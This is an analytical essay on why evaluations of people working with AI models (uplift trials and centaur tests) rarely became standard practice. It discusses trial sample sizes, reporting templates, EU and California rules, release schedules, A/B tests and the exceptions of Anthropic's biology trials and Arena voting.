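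Neither study became part of the regular tests run on new models. Each examined one use of AI at one time, so a reader comparing this month's models would find no equivalent figure for any of them. OpenAI and Anthropic can clearly run experiments with people, and they publish some that are unfavorable to AI, but they haven't repeated the same measurement of how much AI helps people with ordinary tasks for each release.

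### What templates and laws ask for

Standard reporting templates let the company choose whether to test how people perform with a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model card, a short document that many developers now publish. A card describes the model's intended users and how the model's own performance varies between groups of people, so a developer can fill in every heading without observing anyone using the model.

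Outside comparisons of safety reports give some credit for human trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what seven developers reported about their leading models in mid-2025. It lists ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4: one uplift trial, two red-teaming exercises by experts, and seven sets of questions or tasks for the model. It found no biological or chemical evaluations for DeepSeek R1. The comparison also records whether companies published human baselines, which are the scores of people working without the model. A baseline can show that a model beats an expert, but not what the expert could do with the model.

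The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring tests with people. Companies can sign it to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The code lists human uplift studies as one example of a suitable evaluation method, alongside question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations. Companies must choose methods appropriate to the risk, and they can justify choosing methods that involve no participants.

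California's law is less specific about methods. Besides the risk summaries, developers must publish the results of their assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Running an automated test counts as taking part. STREAM's guidance on human trials is still preliminary.

Anthropic names both the California law and the EU code in its compliance framework, which may help explain why its human-run tests are in the chapter on biological and chemical risks. The rules are about catastrophic harm, so a company could follow them fully without finding out whether its new model makes a programmer faster or helps a patient make a better decision.

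## Why tests of the pair rarely became standard

No frontier laboratory appears to have said publicly why it leaves human-AI pairs out of its regular capability tests. The closest evidence is a guide by Anthropic engineers and interviews with researchers who run uplift trials. Both groups cite cost and time, and detecting a modest benefit can indeed take thousands of participants. But Anthropic has paid for expensive trials in biology, and the public tests models on Arena for free. These exceptions are very few, but they suggest that a test with people becomes regular when a release decision depends on the result or when somebody outside the laboratory does the work.

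### How many people a trial needs

Suppose people succeed at a task 50% of the time without a model, and researchers want to know whether a model raises this to 55%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. They also want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If each person does one task, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

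n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 55% requires about 1,560 people per group, compared with about 90 for 50% and 70%.

| Success rates to tell apart | People per group, 5% threshold | People per group, 0.5% threshold |
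|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 150 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 2,650 |
| 70% and 73% | 3,550 | 6,020 |

The last column uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims, which increases the number of participants needed by about 70%.

The last row is the difficult case for a laboratory. If its previous model already raised success from 50% to 70%, the benefit of having AI at all is easy to detect. But a launch announcement is about how the new model differs from the old one, and that difference may be only a few points, which is harder to detect.

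Most trials are much smaller than this. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial of the median size, with two groups of 55 people doing one task each, would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to about 75%, and would usually miss anything much smaller.

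A trial needs fewer people if each person does several tasks. ChatBench's participants each answered nine questions with a chatbot. If the correlation between one person's results on different questions is 0.1, that person's nine answers carry as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.1) = 5 answers from different people. The trial that needed 1,560 people per group would then need about 310. At ChatBench's rates, paying both groups would cost around $4,000.

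Testing people on professional work costs more than testing them on exam questions. If each developer did one two-hour task at the $150 an hour METR first paid, a trial with two groups of 1,560 developers would cost about $940,000. That is a good reason not to run one for every model. Cost is a much weaker excuse for not testing people on exam questions, which a large laboratory could easily afford.

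Software is not much of an obstacle either. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* describes a feature of Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute. The feature lets a person join a running test, interrupt the agent and redirect it, and the log records every intervention. The institute's example uses Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark for agents that work alone. A laboratory could therefore turn some of its existing benchmarks into tests of the pair with little programming, although it would still have to find people to take part.

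### Two or three months between models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A trial that started testing a model at its release would have had two or three months before the next model replaced it. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigorous studies of long tasks can take months or years from design to completion. The biology trial in a physical laboratory had eight weeks of practical work, and its results appeared about six months after that work ended.

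Shorter tests fit within the release schedule. The people who used Mythos Preview in Anthropic's virology trial had three days to do their 16 hours of work, and CheckMate collected all its ratings in two and a half weeks. A laboratory also has its model before the public does, and could prepare the tasks and recruit participants even earlier. The release schedule therefore explains why nobody runs an eight-week trial for each model, but not why nobody runs a three-day one.

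### The same test with different people

One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described reviewers asking why a study hadn't included another model. Testing another model requires new participants, so the study is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run," the researcher explained.

Participants in a later test may also be better at using AI. Suppose people with model A succeed 60% of the time in January, and a new group with model B succeeds 68% of the time in July. If the July group would have scored 65% with model A because of six more months of practice, only 3 points of the 8-point gain come from the new model.

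An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Both results matter when a company decides whether a model is safe to release. A trial measures how well people use the model today, but they will have years to get better at using it after release.

Researchers can deal with the first problem by randomly assigning people to the old or the new model during the same period, as METR did in its November pilot. They can also test participants' skill with AI beforehand and balance the groups. This adds to the cost, and the old model has to remain available, but the comparison is possible.

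The model can also change during a trial. An interviewee working on cybersecurity noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests, although its name had not changed, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The groups remain comparable if everyone receives an update at once, though the trial then measures a changing product, but the comparison may be wrong if only some participants receive it. Outside researchers can do little about this. A laboratory can keep a version of its own model fixed, so the problem gives laboratories little reason to avoid trials.

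Another way to keep conditions constant is to replace the live person with a recording. Google DeepMind (2022) tested agents in a virtual room by taking scenes from interactions between two people and having an agent continue them. In one scene, the instruction was to touch a particular candle. Google DeepMind then ranked the agents by the share of scenes in which they succeeded. The ranking is fair because every agent faces the same human behavior. But a recorded person can't notice a mistake or rephrase an instruction, so the method leaves out much of what a test of the pair should measure.

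### Guidelines that nobody has piloted

Researchers don't agree on what an uplift study is. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a RAND paper uses "uplift" for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute uses it for studies of how bad actors might cause harm. Anthropic uses the word for weapons risks without defining a method. OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model, which a laboratory can measure without participants.

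The guidelines propose a check on any claim about AI's effects. It should be possible to state which people did which task, what access to AI they had, how much it changed the result (with a confidence interval), what the comparison was, and what the time period was. Anthropic's claim that its 5.2 models made otherwise infeasible software migrations possible would fail this check because it includes neither a comparison group nor a confidence interval.

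Good reporting would also let readers judge trials they can't repeat. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that it is often hard to learn from a model card whether participants had a day or a week. Three of the 16 studies were not expected to be published because of security or commercial concerns. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details only to selected reviewers, which seems better than publishing only a conclusion.

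The 33 guidelines are a demanding starting point. Nobody had yet piloted them or tested whether following them improves studies, and the open-science rules that partly inspired them took ten years of use and revision to reach their current form. The guidelines have no lighter version, on the grounds that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. That is true of a single study's conclusions, but without a lighter version, a team with a small budget may ignore the guidelines altogether.

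Human baselines are simpler than tests of the pair because people work without the model. Even so, *Position*, a review of 115 human baselines, found that their methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to compare people with models.

The lack of standards makes the results less useful, but it hasn't stopped laboratories from running trials. OpenAI published its biology trial in 2024, before either these guidelines or the STREAM reporting standard existed. Laboratories don't seem to be waiting for standards, which seem more likely to follow once trials become regular.

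### What developers want from a test

An engineering guide from Anthropic compares six ways to evaluate AI agents. Automated tests can run after every code change, while "systematic human studies" are expensive, slow and hard to run often. The guide recommends reserving human studies for checking automated graders and judging subjective work.

The engineers, though, use "human studies" to mean trained raters grading an agent's output. None of their six methods is a trial in which people do a task with and without AI, although they don't reject such trials. Their advice shows which tests Anthropic's staff find useful in daily work, but it is for teams building agents, so it doesn't directly explain what the company puts in a system card.

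Developers value evaluations that give a team "a clear hill to climb". A test of the pair is poorly suited to this because comparing 20 versions of a model, with 1,560 people using each, would take 31,200 participants. An automated test needs no participants, and its score can serve directly as a reward in training. This is probably the strongest practical reason for developers to prefer automated tests.

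Some laboratory staff are evidently considering more than scores that software can check. thetranscriptdesk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an edited transcript of Matt Turck's interview with the OpenAI researcher, lists the move from verifiable rewards to "messy user utility and realistic evals" as one of its topics. However, realistic evaluations need not include people, and a simulated user would be much easier to build into training.

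Marketing may matter too. In ChatBench, GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from about 25 points to 9 when people used the models, so a launch chart of assisted scores would have made GPT-4o look less impressive. Detecting the smaller gap would also have taken nearly eight times as many answers, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. A company selling agents as able to work alone could also use scores from models working alone to support that claim. No laboratory has said that it avoids testing pairs for these reasons, and only one employee of an AI company agreed to talk to Paskov and colleagues, so this part of the explanation is guesswork.

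The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds two more reasons why centaur evaluations are rare. Many machine learning teams have little experience designing experiments, and in the tradition of Turing's imitation game, a person working with the machine can seem like a distraction. Inexperience may well hold back small teams, but it can't explain the choices of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both run controlled trials with people.

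### Experiments on a company's own users

Companies can also learn how a model affects its users through A/B tests, in which they give different users different versions of a product and compare the results. Anthropic's engineers write that these tests measure real outcomes, such as whether users complete a task or keep using the product. The tests can take days or weeks, and they show less about why a result changed.

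A company whose product has many users can overcome the sample-size problem. If it gives each of two models to 10,000 users, and about half of the users complete a task, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points in completion rates. The users bring their own work, and the company doesn't have to pay them.

But the measures can mislead. Software can record that a user accepted an answer even if the user finds a mistake in it a week later. A user may also send more messages because the first reply was useless. Unless the company withholds AI from some users, an A/B test compares two models and can't measure uplift over having no AI.

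The way companies usually release products could provide part of the missing comparison. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often can't give everyone a new system at once. If server capacity or location decides who gets it first, researchers can compare those users with people who are still waiting. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would otherwise have done about equally well. Starting with the keenest customers would create the same problem as comparing volunteers with everyone else.

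Laboratories may well have better evidence about their users than they publish. The engineering guide recommends A/B tests, but it doesn't report how often Anthropic runs them on new models or what the results were. Private results can be enough for a product manager, but everyone without access to them has to rely on published benchmark scores.

### If the model does the whole task

As agents take over longer tasks, the pairing of a person with a model can seem temporary. If a model works for hours without help and does better than a person with a model, testing the pair may seem unnecessary.

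People still choose an agent's goal and decide whether to accept its result. Suppose an agent gets 95 of 100 tasks right. If one reviewer catches three of the five errors and another catches only one, two errors reach the customer in the first case and four in the second, but the model-alone score is 95% in both. A clearer report from the agent might help the second reviewer do as well as the first, and a test without people would not measure that improvement.

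The pair's work does change. A person may spend ten minutes giving instructions and twenty checking the results instead of having a long conversation with the model, and tests built around chatting will become less relevant. The guidelines for randomized trials acknowledge that they may not account for how people will work with more autonomous systems.

A declining need for tests of the pair doesn't explain well why they rarely became standard in the past. When HALIE appeared in 2022, a language model could do very little without a person typing prompts and correcting its output. The argument for testing the pair was at its strongest then, but developers still didn't adopt HALIE.

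### Biology trials and Arena votes

A good explanation of why these tests are rare should also account for the exceptions. Anthropic's biology trials measure the pair. Arena's votes are by far the most successful regular test that needs live people, though they don't measure the pair.

| Explanation | Anthropic's biology trials | Arena's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Poor fit: biologists with doctorates worked for up to 16 hours each | Good fit: visitors vote for free |
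| Speed | Partial fit: the trials took days, and some releases had none | Good fit: new votes arrive all the time |
| Comparability | Poor fit: Anthropic compared groups that had three days with one that had four | Good fit: the same person judges both models at once |
| Missing standards | Poor fit: the trials began without any | Poor fit: Arena wrote its own rules |
| Developers' incentives | Good fit: the result can affect safeguards | Good fit: first place is publicity |
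| Private substitutes | Good fit: ordinary product data can't settle the question | Good fit: a private vote brings no publicity |
| Diminishing need | Poor fit: the model alone did at least as well as its users, and the trial still mattered | Not relevant: the person only judges |

Only two explanations, developers' incentives and private substitutes, fit both columns well. The lack of a private substitute explains why a laboratory's own data would not have been enough in these two cases, but not why the laboratory wants a result. Incentives could explain that, but the term is so vague that it fits almost any case. A more specific version is that a laboratory pays for a test of the pair when the result could change what it does with the model.

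Anthropic created its own need for such trials. Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company pledged in 2023 not to release certain models until it had adequate safety measures. When internal tests found Claude Opus 4 better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons, Anthropic launched it with stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy behind this decision voluntary, so the company could also remove that need.

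The best evidence for this explanation is that the virology trial was missing from the next two Mythos system cards, when its result could hardly have changed the safeguards. Unusually, the reason is documented, because Anthropic has given this kind of reason for omitting uplift trials.

A company may not make trials with people standard even when a decision depends on the results. OpenAI and Google also have to decide whether their models need biological safeguards, but they appear to rely less on such trials. A company can instead use automated tests and expert judgment, and add safeguards when in doubt. That may be safer, but it leaves the size of the uplift unknown.

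Arena supports the second half of the explanation, that outsiders can make a test regular by supplying the labor. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea as putting models in front of millions of users and letting them vote. In return, the users get free access to the latest models. Dynabench's task was harder, and it mostly had to pay people to do it, while CheckMate's unpaid mathematicians produced only 25 entries.

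The same arrangement would be difficult to extend to measuring uplift, because some people would have to do the task without a model, and a website that attracts visitors with free AI has nothing to offer them. Arena could more easily compare pairs of people and models by giving visitors the same task with different models and marking their work. That would show which model is the better assistant, but not whether people do better with it than without a model.

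### Who might pay for a regular trial

For ordinary work, the customer usually makes the decision that depends on how the pair performs. A hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant needs to know how well its own doctors perform with each assistant, but by then the laboratory has already released the model. If enough large customers refused to buy without a score for people using the model, laboratories would have a commercial reason to produce one before launch, but there is little sign of this so far.

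Paskov and colleagues see a collective problem in which each research team invents its own tasks and methods, and no company has a reason to pay for what all of them need. They suggest that governments and charities could fund the shared parts. If five companies each ran their own trial to detect a rise from 50% to 55%, they would need 5 × 2 × 1,560 = 15,600 people. Sharing one control group would cut this by 40%, to 6 × 1,560 = 9,360. But all five results would then depend on that group, so if its members happened to do badly, every model would look more helpful than it was.
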